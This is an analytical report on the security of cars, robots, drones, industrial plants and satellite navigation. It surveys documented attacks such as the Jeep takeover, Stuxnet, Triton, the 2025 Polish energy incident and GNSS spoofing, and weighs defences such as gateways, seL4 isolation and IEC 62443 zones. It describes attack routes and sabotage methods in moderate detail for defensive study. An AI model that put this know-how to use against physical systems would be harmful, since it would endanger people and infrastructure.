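A CAN message has no field that identifies the sender. *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2015), a summary of the experiments described below, lists this among CAN's weaknesses, along with how easily the bus can be blocked by flooding it. If the CD player sends a message with the number for wheel speed, the brake controller can't distinguish it from one sent by the wheel sensor. Leaving out the sender was reasonable in 1986, when the manufacturer chose every part on the bus and outsiders needed physical access to reach it,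 but it stopped being reasonable when manufacturers connected some of the same units to the telephone network.

### Taking over real cars

In 2010 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage, tested what an attacker on a car's internal network could do. They connected a computer to the diagnostic port under the steering wheel, which US law has required since 1996. They worked first with parts on a bench, then a car on jacks, and finally a car driving on a closed airfield. They could apply or release individual brakes regardless of what the driver did. Fisher and colleagues add that all the car's CAN buses were linked, and that the researchers could use this to replace the software on every control unit.

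Critics replied that anyone who can plug a computer into a car can also cut its brake lines. The researchers accepted the objection and spent the next year looking for ways in that didn't require touching the car. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, describes several that each gave them control of the whole car: a repair shop's diagnostic computer, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, the car's built-in mobile connection, and a music file that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player.

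Checkoway and colleagues asked whether flaws in cars have the same causes as flaws in desktop software, and whether the same defences would work. For the flaws that let an intruder in, the answer is mostly yes. The CD player, for instance, had a memory-safety flaw of the kind that Google has nearly eliminated from new Android code. The larger difference was what an intruder could reach afterwards. A hijacked music app on a phone is confined to its own process and permissions, but the hijacked CD player shared a network with the brakes, because the manufacturer wanted it to play warning chimes and receive updates over the same wires.

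The researchers didn't name the car, partly because they thought the weaknesses were common across the industry. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did name theirs, a Jeep Cherokee. They broke in through its mobile connection while a reporter from *Wired* was driving it on a highway. They operated the air conditioning, radio and wipers, and then disabled the transmission, which slowed the Jeep to a crawl in traffic. Fisher and colleagues write that the demonstration showed no fundamentally new security problem, but it led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, couldn't update them over the air, so it posted USB sticks to their owners.

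Perfect device security would have prevented all of these takeovers. Outsiders ran their own code, and the brakes and transmission acted on messages that only the car's units should have been able to send.

### Gateways, authenticated messages and updates

Carmakers have since added several protections, all of which have counterparts on a phone. One is a gateway, a computer that sits between the car's buses and forwards only the messages on a list. It can keep the radio from sending anything to the brakes, much as Android keeps an app from using the camera without permission. But some units need to send messages to another bus to do their work. The gateway has to forward a parking assistant's steering messages, for example, so an intruder who controls the parking assistant can send them too.

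Authenticated messages include the missing proof of origin. The sender computes a short code from the message, a counter and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the codes differ. The counter lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

A classic CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, so one common profile of AUTOSAR, the car industry's software standard, shortens the authentication code to 24 bits. A random guess then has about a one in 17 million chance of being right. That is better protection on a bus where a receiver can raise an alarm after a few wrong codes than for a bank transfer that an attacker could try to forge as many times as they liked, where it would be weak. Newer versions of CAN have room for longer codes. A code of any length shows only that the sender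 has the key, so a hijacked unit, which still has its own key, can send false messages of the kind it normally sends.

Remote updates have made the clearest difference. In 2016 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, applied the brakes of a Tesla from several miles away. Tesla sent a fix to its cars over the air within about ten days, whereas Jeep owners had to wait for a USB stick and install the update themselves.

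UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, made this kind of work a legal duty. To get a new type of vehicle approved, a manufacturer must show that it has a process for managing cyber risks throughout the vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and for detecting and responding to attacks. The regulation leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer. The European Union has applied it to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because its electronics predated the rule. The United States does not apply the regulation.

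Disclosures in 2025 showed how these protections can fall short. In April the security firm PCAutomotive demonstrated that an attacker could enter a 2020 Nissan Leaf through its entertainment system and turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. One flaw the firm listed was poor filtering of messages between CAN buses, and filtering those messages is a gateway's main job. Nissan declined to give details of its countermeasures. In January Sam Curry and Shubham Shah had reported a flaw in a Subaru employee website that let them unlock and start cars remotely, which Subaru fixed within a day. Authenticating messages inside the car would not have blocked these commands, because they came from Subaru's real servers.

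Neither case can settle whether Regulation 155 works, because the Leaf went on sale before the rule applied and the Subaru flaw was in a website that served North America and Japan. The cases do suggest that a car with a gateway still falls far short of a phone's isolation. Any improvement will also be slow to reach the road, since people commonly drive a car for well over a decade.

### ROS and ROS 2

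Robotics has repeated much of this history. The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is middleware that researchers began developing in 2007 so that laboratories could share code. Messages travel on named channels, such as one for camera images and another for wheel speed commands. In the original ROS, any program that could reach the robot's network could list the channels, read them and publish on them. The robot would act on a speed command from any of these programs, just as a brake controller on a CAN bus acts on a command from any device on the bus.

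This suited a laboratory where everyone on the network was a colleague. But some laboratories had connected their robots to the internet. Nicholas DeMarinis, Stefanie Tellex and colleagues at Brown University scanned the internet's address space in 2017 and 2018 and found more than 100 machines running ROS that anyone could reach. Some were running simulations, but others appeared to be real robots that a stranger could have moved. With the owners' permission, the team used the internet to view images from one robot's camera and move the robot, which was at another university. A hundred machines is far fewer than the 1.5 million Shark vacuums counted in one cloud region, but the count leaves out robots behind firewalls, which the scan couldn't detect. Those robots would have been just as open to an intruder who had already taken over a laptop in the same building.

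ROS 2, the redesigned version, has security features that closely resemble Android's. Each program can have its own certificate, and a signed file lists the channels it may read or write. The middleware can also encrypt messages. With all these features switched on, a hijacked camera program couldn't publish a speed command, because its permissions wouldn't include that channel.

ROS 2 leaves these features off unless the developer turns them on, and there are practical reasons why many don't:

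- Somebody has to create keys for every program, install them on the right computers, renew them, and work out exactly which channels each program needs. If the list omits one, a message fails to arrive and part of the robot stops working.
- Encryption takes time, and more of it for larger messages. A command to a joint is a few bytes, but a camera or a laser scanner produces megabytes every second. A controller that runs 500 times a second has two milliseconds for each cycle, and any delay from encryption has to fit within them.

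The security features have also had flaws. Gelei Deng and colleagues, in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), built a formal model of how the programs exchange credentials and permissions, and checked it for states that should be impossible. They found four vulnerabilities that an attacker could use to obtain permissions nobody had granted, and tested them on simulated and physical robots. The organisation that maintains ROS acknowledged the findings. Such flaws are common in new security software, and engineers can fix them.

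More fundamentally, the keys are only as safe as the computer that stores them. Many robots run most of their programs on one Linux computer, sometimes under one user account. An intruder who gains full control of that computer can read every program's key and sign messages as any program. The Unitree takeovers gave attackers this level of control. Authentication therefore has to be combined with isolation, as it is on a phone.

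Researchers have paid this layer little attention lately. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026 in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, and found middleware and networking among the least studied areas. Part of the gap is due to their focus on robots that use large AI models, as they included conventional robot security only where it directly supports such machines. They also warn that the number of papers on a weakness doesn't show how dangerous it is. Robots with new AI models are still vulnerable to forged speed commands, which work the same way whether the program that normally sends them is a VLA model or a simple script.

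### An emergency stop that anyone could press

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is an expensive four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that the robot ran ROS 2 without authentication by default, so anyone who joined its network could read all its data. The link between the robot and its operator's tablet also had no encryption or authentication, so an attacker could impersonate the tablet and take full control of the robot.

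Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app. The first let an attacker connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its control interface without logging in. The attacker could then watch the cameras, drive the robot, manage its sensors, and pause or stop it, including with the emergency stop. The second let another person join a session unnoticed. The third let an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE rated all three high severity. It knew of no fix when it published the advisory on 27 July 2026, and it had reported none when it disclosed the earlier flaws in October 2025.

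NIST points out that requiring a login for the emergency stop would be a mistake, although a phone engineer would put one in front of every function on that list. An open stop button lets a stranger interrupt the robot's work, and a legged robot may fall over when its motors lose power. Factories accept a similar nuisance when they mount red stop buttons where any passer-by can press them. No similar reason justifies leaving the movement controls open.

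The third flaw is arguably the worst for safety. An operator who sees the robot walking towards someone must at least be able to stop it, and an attacker who has locked the operator out may have removed that ability. A separate stop that doesn't depend on the app or the Wi-Fi would still be available.

### Verified software in a quadcopter and a helicopter

In the examples so far, manufacturers applied the protections used in phones late or not at all. The best evidence that these protections can work inside a moving machine comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that applied them more strictly than phone makers do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran HACMS to find out whether formal verification could protect vehicles from remote attack. It hired professional attackers to test the same machines before and after the protections were added.

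The researchers worked on a small commercial quadcopter, which they could share freely, and then transferred the methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself but has room for pilots.

Before any changes to the vehicles, the attackers had six weeks with each one, its documents and its source code. They took over the quadcopter in flight, making it ignore its operator and obey them. The helicopter's designers had built it to be safe in the ordinary sense but had not planned for attackers. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attackers compromised it within an hour and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked.

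The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, in a language that rules out memory-safety flaws. Fisher and colleagues report that they proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software has no memory-safety flaws.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication.
- Any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the quadcopter will eventually lead the motor controller to act on it.

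The last property has no obvious counterpart in phone security, where it is nearly always acceptable to discard a doubtful message. A quadcopter that ignored every command would be secure against forged ones, but its operator couldn't land it. The attackers again had six weeks and all the source code, and this time they failed to break in.

### The seL4 kernel

Rewriting everything is rarely possible, so in the next phase the researchers left some untrusted software on board. Like the helicopter, the quadcopter had two computers. A flight computer kept it in the air, and a mission computer communicated with the ground and ran a camera program on ordinary Linux. The researchers assumed an attacker could take over the camera program and relied on a small operating-system kernel called seL4 to contain the damage.

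A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, and how they communicate. If it has a flaw, every barrier between programs may fail. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires in every case. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they also proved that a component can never gain more access than the system's configuration gives it, and can't read or change another component's data without permission.

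seL4 took about two person-years to design and build and 11 more to prove correct, not counting nine spent improving tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code. At the same effort per line of code, proving the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have taken roughly 96 person-years. A verified kernel makes that proof unnecessary because it confines the unproved parts.

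The quadcopter's design also shows how to limit the risks of a CAN bus. Its mission and flight computers communicated over one. The bus had the usual weaknesses and couldn't identify a message's sender, but the camera program had no connection to the bus, and only one program on the mission computer could send messages over it. That program checked the authentication of every message to the flight computer, and seL4 guaranteed that nothing could bypass the check.

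The attackers then received full administrator control of the Linux partition containing the camera program, which a real intruder would have to work to get. They could run any code there, but after six weeks they had not escaped from the partition or disturbed the flight of either vehicle. In one test they destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was in the air, and the quadcopter kept flying.

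In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board and flew a course by itself during two cyberattacks. In one, malicious camera software tried to change the route and take the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The other used a virus on a USB stick of the kind a maintenance worker might plug in. The helicopter lost some subsystems but stayed on course, and the pilot never touched the controls. Boeing's engineers had done most of the conversion, and in an earlier test the pilot had noticed no difference in handling.

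In their final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the attackers called the vehicles resilient "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". They reported no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the verified components. In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON and invited hackers there to attack it. Gernot (2021) reported on the seL4 mailing list that they failed too. This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests because the conference lasted only a few days, while the earlier attackers had six weeks and the full source code.

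HACMS is strong evidence for the optimists. Attackers took over the vehicle within an hour before the project's changes, and the same attackers, with similar access, failed afterward because of the proofs. For messages inside a machine, engineers can come close to the perfect security assumed in this report's test, at least on vehicles of this size.

### What the proofs did not cover

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) goes further, claiming that the agency's tools can prove the absence of exploitable flaws across nearly all US military systems. Fisher and colleagues, who ran the programme, were more careful, writing that formal methods cannot solve every security problem and that a proof holds only if its assumptions are true.

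They give the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a compiler translates source code into processor instructions). A team that stress-tested C compilers found flaws in CompCert too, in an unverified part and in the hardware description on which the proof relied. The team found no wrong translations in the verified core after about six years of processor time.

The HACMS proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long another takes. No single proof showed that either vehicle as a whole was secure, and the helicopter's flight computer still ran an unverified commercial operating system. The researchers accepted this because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Jamming was also out of scope, since no software can stop a stranger from transmitting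 noise. A vehicle can at best notice that it has lost contact and follow a plan prepared for that case, which again requires somebody to decide what a safe state is for an aircraft in mid-air.

Cost and habit have limited adoption. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that the quadcopter's autopilot software is not widely used, even though anyone can download it. The kernel has been adopted more widely. In *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, the seL4 Foundation includes cars and aerospace among those sectors, but says many of the products are not public, so outsiders can't judge how many vehicles rely on it.

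Isolation also works for newer AI software. In a simulation with real hardware in the loop, Collins Aerospace (2025) used a partition on seL4 to run an unmodified program that coordinates several drones. A robot maker could confine a learned policy in the same way. An intruder who took over the policy's partition then couldn't alter the safety filter or read other programs' keys. But the policy's movement commands, including mistaken ones, would still reach the motors, because the policy has to send them to control the robot.

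HACMS did add one check on behaviour, a verified geofence. It overrode any other program that tried to take the aircraft outside a set area, whether because of an attack or an ordinary software error. Engineers could verify the geofence because "stay inside this boundary" is easy to write as a formula. But it depends on a correct position, so a false navigation signal could defeat it without invalidating any proof.

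Cofer and colleagues' most important assumption was that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. This is defensible for a military drone, since its designers can't know in advance what a commander may need. But the proofs therefore offer no protection against a disgruntled operator or someone who has stolen an operator's credentials.

Amorim and colleagues tried to close this gap. Common drone software accepts some commands that are harmless at one point in a flight and disastrous at another, and its maintainers seldom treat this as a flaw worth fixing. The team placed a monitor between the ground station and the flight software to check each command against rules about order, values and circumstances. They used seL4 to keep an intruder elsewhere on the drone from bypassing the monitor. They tested the design in simulation on three kinds of harmful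 but permitted commands. The monitor can block only what its rules describe, so someone who understands the aircraft must work out beforehand which permitted commands are dangerous, and when.

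## Industrial control: permitted commands that cause damage

Operators of power stations, refineries and factories have long had to work out which permitted commands are dangerous, and when. Their experience is useful because some of these plants have been sabotaged, whereas most known takeovers of robots and cars were researchers' demonstrations.

### How a plant is run

A boiler that supplies steam to a turbine has sensors that measure its water level, temperature and pressure. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads these measurements, runs a short program, and adjusts the valves, pumps and burner. It repeats this cycle continuously, typically many times a second. The program consists of hand-written rules, such as opening the feed valve when the water falls below a certain level.

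Operators in a control room monitor the process on screens and can change targets such as the steam pressure. The screens often run on ordinary Windows computers, as does the software engineers use to write and load the PLCs' programs. An intruder who takes over one of these computers can usually send the PLCs any command its normal user could.

Many plants also have a safety controller with its own sensors and shut-off valves. If the pressure gets too high, the safety controller cuts off the fuel regardless of what the PLC is doing. Engineers keep the two systems separate so that a single fault can't disable both.

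### Valid commands and safe commands

A command is valid if it is correctly formed and comes from a source the controller accepts. Whether it is safe depends on the state of the process when it arrives. A boiler's PLC routinely opens the feed valve, but if the boiler has run dry and its metal has overheated, the incoming water flashes into steam and can burst the vessel. The command is identical in both cases, so checking its format or signature won't reveal the danger.

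Commercial freezers regularly warm up for a short time to melt built-up frost. In October 2026 attackers used this defrost function against French supermarkets. According to Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026), they reportedly forced defrosting to run continuously and raised the target temperature far above freezing. ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026) gives the French finance minister's count of about 700 affected supermarkets out of 10,000. Some had to throw food away, and prosecutors are looking into possible fires. A second wave hit retailers in seven other countries in early November, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), and French authorities also confirmed tampering with cold storage at three sites of the national blood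 service.

Better device security would have prevented this. France's cybersecurity agency found a flaw in software from Danfoss, the Danish company that supplied the refrigeration controls, and Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received updates. A simple check on the freezer's condition would also have helped. Six hours of defrosting is a problem no matter who gave the command, and a clock and a thermometer are enough to detect it. The thermometer should be separate from the main controller, since attackers who can change the defrost settings may also be able to change any limit stored in the same software.

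### Stuxnet: normal readings on the screen

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010, reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, almost a fifth of the country's total. The centrifuges were fast-spinning cylinders that separated one form of uranium from another. News organisations have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither government has openly admitted responsibility.

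Much of the operation went through ordinary office computers. Stuxnet spread on USB sticks, so it could reach machines with no internet connection, and it exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't yet know about. Parts of it had valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies, so Windows installed them without a warning. Within months of its discovery, investigators had counted over 100,000 infected machines. It did little harm to nearly all of them, because it stayed inactive unless it found the Siemens software used to program PLCs.

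To cause the damage at Natanz, the attackers had to know how the plant had arranged its motors and PLCs, and which speeds would wear out a centrifuge. When Stuxnet found PLCs that matched this arrangement, it changed their program to send the motors harmful speed commands. Setting motor speeds was the PLCs' normal function, and the motors followed the commands. Meanwhile, the operators saw a recording of normal readings, and false sensor signals kept the system from shutting itself down.

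Perfect device security would have kept Stuxnet out, since it was unauthorised code. Once it was in, the operators had little chance of noticing, because they monitored the centrifuges through the same computers the attackers had altered. A gauge with its own wiring and dial might have revealed the wrong speeds.

Attackers still use this technique. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on an Iran-linked group that has targeted American water utilities. The research is by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group has gone from putting slogans on operators' screens in 2023 to rewriting PLC programs and faking the values operators see.

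### Triton: an accidental shutdown

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could disable the protection those controllers provided. The US Treasury later sanctioned a Russian state research institute that it said had built the tools.

The attackers again went through Windows computers, one of which was connected to the safety controllers. From there they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch meant to block reprogramming, but staff had left several of the keys in the position that allowed it.

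The attackers needed detailed knowledge of one manufacturer's safety equipment to get this far. They would have needed to know the plant as well to hurt anyone, because a plant whose safety controllers don't work runs normally until something else goes wrong. They would have had to cause a dangerous condition, such as excessive pressure, and keep the operators from correcting it. Investigators have not publicly established how close the attackers were to being able to do that.

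In June 2017 the attackers accidentally triggered the safety system, which shut down the plant. Staff took this for a mechanical problem, and the malware was found only when a second shutdown in August led to an investigation. Safety controllers of this kind run the same program on several processors and go to a safe state if the processors disagree. Engineers included that check to catch failing electronics, but here it responded to tampering. Functional safety exposed an intruder whom the plant's device security had missed, although attackers who made fewer mistakes could have stayed hidden. Shutting down was also the right response for a chemical plant, but it would not always be right for a mobile robot.

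### Poland: controllers that wouldn't restart

The best-documented recent disruption happened in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyberattacks, has published two detailed accounts of it.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms. The attackers disabled equipment that the grid operators used to control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Many of the devices still had their default passwords. Some could have checked the signature on new firmware, but nobody had turned that feature on. At a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to wipe the office and server computers, but ordinary security software blocked them.

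The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they reached it from a wind farm, over a private mobile network that connected both sites to the grid operator, and entered through a device with a default password. After exploring for a week, they switched several Siemens PLCs to STOP mode and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The plant's operators recovered quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

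Nearly all of the attack depended on ordinary network skills, such as finding exposed login pages and trying passwords. The attackers needed industrial knowledge to recognise the PLCs and communicate with them, but very little knowledge of steam turbines, because STOP is a standard function that engineers use during maintenance. The command was valid and fairly safe for the turbine, but a longer outage could have harmed the 50,000 people who depended on the plant for heat in late December.

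The plant's staff at first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. This was a reasonable guess, since a contractor could have sent the same command by mistake.

Destroying a machine usually takes more knowledge than stopping it, which gives plants some protection. That protection may be shrinking. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites a finding by the industrial security company Dragos that in 2025 intruders were mapping the control loops of critical infrastructure, which would give them this knowledge. The supermarket attackers needed little of it, because food spoils when a freezer warms up.

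### Tampering with a robot arm

Factory robots have the same weakness. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, examined a six-jointed arm made by ABB, a major manufacturer. The arm can carry 6 kilograms and works inside a cage. They found flaws that let someone on the same network take over its controller without a password, and they identified five things that such an intruder could tamper with:

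- The control loop's settings, which determine how closely each joint follows its planned path.
- The operator's view of the robot, such as whether the handheld control unit reports that the motors are on.
- The robot's actual state, such as whether it is in manual or automatic mode.
- The program that describes the task.
- The calibration data, from which the controller works out the true position of each joint.

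To test the effect on accuracy, the researchers changed one setting for one joint and told the arm to move in a straight line. It strayed from its normal path by less than 2 millimetres. A person watching would probably not notice, but the error could ruin a part. A slightly misplaced weld in a car body could endanger its driver.

The danger to people nearby came from a false display. Quarta and colleagues altered the handheld unit to show manual mode with the motors off when the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. An operator who trusted the display might walk up to an arm that could move at any moment. The altered display couldn't disable the arm's emergency stop, which had its own electrical circuit, but the researchers point out that a confused operator may react too slowly to use it.

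The researchers prepared a third attack that would have driven the joints past their physical limits, but they didn't run it because it could have wrecked the robot. A technician who normally operated the arm looked at the altered files and confirmed that they would be destructive. His judgment is weaker evidence than a test, but the researchers also examined the controller's checks on speed and position and found that an intruder could bypass them.

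ABB fixed or mitigated all the flaws the researchers reported. Phones had long had protections against most of them, including signed firmware and barriers between programs. When the researchers pointed out how poorly the controller protected its passwords, ABB answered that the login system was meant more for safety than security, to give users different roles and keep them from making mistakes. That makes sense if everyone on the network is a colleague, which the designers of ROS also assumed.

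Even with those flaws fixed, a controller cannot easily detect a harmful setting. ABB sells the same controller with many different arms, and each arm can hold tools and parts of different weights, so the controller has to accept a wide range of values. A value that is right for one arm may make another unstable. Quarta and colleagues recommend that each factory sign its own configuration files, which would block changes by outsiders but would not stop an authorised engineer from entering the wrong weight.

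The researchers were also concerned about collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage. On one ABB model, software alone appeared to control the switch between manual and automatic mode, with no physical key. They inferred this from reading the software and had no such robot to test. If they were right, an intruder could have made the arm move at full speed next to someone who believed it was in manual mode.

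### Why plants patch slowly

A plant prioritizes safety and continuous operation over secrecy, so it can't treat its computers as an office does. An office can disconnect a computer that may be compromised and lose only an afternoon's work, but disconnecting the PLC that regulates a boiler leaves the boiler unregulated until the safety controller shuts it down.

Stopping is also expensive. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive at the robot maker FANUC who said that unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute in lost profit. Updates therefore tend to wait for the next planned shutdown, which may be months away. Schneier warns that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, and the delay gives them time to use it. Some updates never arrive, and security specialists call the known flaws that remain unfixed "forever-days."

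The difference in priorities also affects how operators respond to an attack. The operators of the smaller Polish plant reset the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. This shortened the outage but erased the logs, which Siemens could not recover. An office team would normally have saved such evidence first. The operators' choice is easy to defend, because they believed a contractor had made an error and they had a heating plant to restart, but it contributed to the investigation taking more than three months.

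### IEC 62443: zones, conduits and security levels

Plants can't patch quickly, so they need protection that works even when some machines have known flaws. IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for industrial control system security, provides this protection by dividing the plant into zones.

Engineers first group equipment with similar security needs into zones. The office network, the control room, the boiler's PLCs and the safety controllers might each be a separate zone. Equipment in different zones may communicate only through controlled links, which the standards call conduits. A conduit might be a firewall that lets the control room read and change the boiler's settings but blocks all traffic from the office.

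Each zone then gets a target security level, based on an assessment of what could go wrong there. The levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

| Level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

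A plant can therefore put most of its effort where a break-in would do the most harm. Phone makers similarly isolate apps from each other so that the phone's owner doesn't have to, but a plant's engineers must set the boundaries themselves and can overlook a connection. In Poland, they overlooked the private mobile network, on which any device could contact any other. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust such networks no more than the internet and to allow only the connections they need.

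A conduit also has to let through the commands that operators use to run the plant. If operators can change the steam pressure from the control room, so can an intruder who has taken over an operator's computer. The group that Unit 42 studied used genuine engineering software, so its traffic resembled an engineer's normal session, and a firewall that checks only the form of a message would have had trouble telling the two apart. The utilities had not used zones, however, and their PLCs were directly reachable from the internet, so zones would have made the attack much harder.

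The standards do require some checking of what a command would do. Control systems must validate the content of their inputs, for instance by rejecting a target outside its permitted range, and must put their outputs into a predetermined state if they can't operate normally. A range check that intruders couldn't alter would have stopped the absurd target temperature in the supermarket freezers, but it would not stop the feed valve from opening on a dry boiler, because "open" is always within the valve's range.

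### What it takes to recognise a dangerous command

In every attack in this section, someone without authorisation logged in or ran code, so perfect device security would have prevented all of them. Many plants could become much safer with security that is far from perfect. US agencies warned in 2026 that hackers were exploiting industrial devices connected to the public internet, and the World Economic Forum reports that several of these attacks caused disruption and financial loss. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* describes a four-day shutdown of a British power plant as the kind of low-effort attack that a few basic defences prevent. Nozomi sells such defences, but the default passwords in the Polish case support the same conclusion.

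Device security can't block a harmful command from someone who is allowed to give it, such as a contractor who stops the wrong PLC, or from an intruder who has obtained a real operator's access. In both cases, the plant needs a way to predict what the command will do, which requires a model of the process.

The model can be as simple as an interlock, a rule that blocks an action in certain conditions, such as keeping the feed valve shut while the boiler's metal is too hot. More elaborate models simulate the process and raise an alarm when the measurements differ from the expected behaviour without explanation. Both kinds work regardless of who sent the command or why. However, they can cause unnecessary stops, which plants may find costly enough to switch the protection off. They also depend on accurate measurements, so Stuxnet's false readings would have made any model that relied on them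 unreliable.

Engineers work out these rules in hazard studies. A team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with too much flow, too little, or flow in the wrong direction. This is slow, but a boiler has a limited number of valves and may stay the same for decades, so the team can cover nearly everything that matters.

A caged robot arm is still close to this situation because the cage keeps out most of the unexpected, but the kitchen robot is much further from it. Whether it can safely move its gripper 30 centimetres to the left depends on what the gripper is holding, how hot that is and who is standing there. An international specification for collaborative robots limits how hard a robot may press against each part of the body. These limits are useful because they apply whatever the robot is doing, but they were written for contact with the robot itself, so a robot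 could stay within them while pouring hot oil on someone's hand.

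## Sensors: false signals that no software check can authenticate

Stuxnet's false readings came from altered software, but an attacker can also falsify a measurement before any software handles it. Cameras, microphones and navigation receivers turn light, sound and radio waves into numbers. The sensor can then encrypt and sign those numbers, and the controller can verify that they came from that sensor and that nobody changed them on the way. But the signature can't show that the light bounced off a real pedestrian or that the radio waves came from a real satellite, because it only covers what happens after the measurement.

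Sensor spoofing, as in the kitchen example, exploits this. How much it matters in practice depends on how well it works outside a laboratory, which varies a lot between types of sensor.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver, such as the GPS chip in a drone, measures how long signals from several satellites took to arrive and converts the times into distances. It needs at least four satellites to work out four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that civilian GPS signals have no authentication or encryption. A receiver that locks on to a stronger imitation will therefore calculate its position from the false signal.

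People routinely spoof satellite navigation signals outside experiments. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without noticing. The problem is worst around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions that spoofing near Mexico hampered US border-patrol drone missions. Waqas (2026), in *367,000-Ship Study Finds Global GPS Spoofing, Red Sea Activity Before Grounding*, describes a study that detected spoofing in the Red Sea months before the ship MSC Antonia ran aground in May 2025, though the timing doesn't prove that spoofing caused the accident.

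Steering a particular machine is harder than confusing every receiver in a region. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas made a small hovering helicopter drone descend by spoofing its GPS from about half a kilometre away, and a safety pilot had to take over. For cars, *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a standard catalogue of attacks that rates subtle spoofing, where the false signal takes over without an obvious jump in position, as very unlikely. Such an attack requires a lot of knowledge and equipment, but the catalogue rates its possible impact as high.

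### Signing the satellites' messages

The European Union has been signing the messages from its Galileo navigation satellites through an operational service called OSNMA since 24 July 2025. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have needed a tachograph that supports OSNMA since December 2025. A tachograph records a vehicle's journeys but doesn't steer it. Manufacturers are only beginning to use the service in machines that move by themselves.

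Galileo satellites send their data with a short code computed from a secret key, and reveal the key in a later transmission. By the time a forger could use the key, receivers treat it as expired. This works only if the receiver's clock is roughly correct. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) falsified the receiver's clock as well as the satellite signal. All four receivers they tested, two commercial and two based on open-source software, then accepted false positions as authentic.

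The attack didn't break the cryptography. Device security would help against it, because a receiver with a trustworthy clock would have rejected the expired keys. But OSNMA has a more basic limit, because it authenticates a message's content but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. If someone delays one satellite's signal by a millionth of a second, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 300 metres even though every bit of the message is genuine. The Service Centre says that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, which drowns out the signal.

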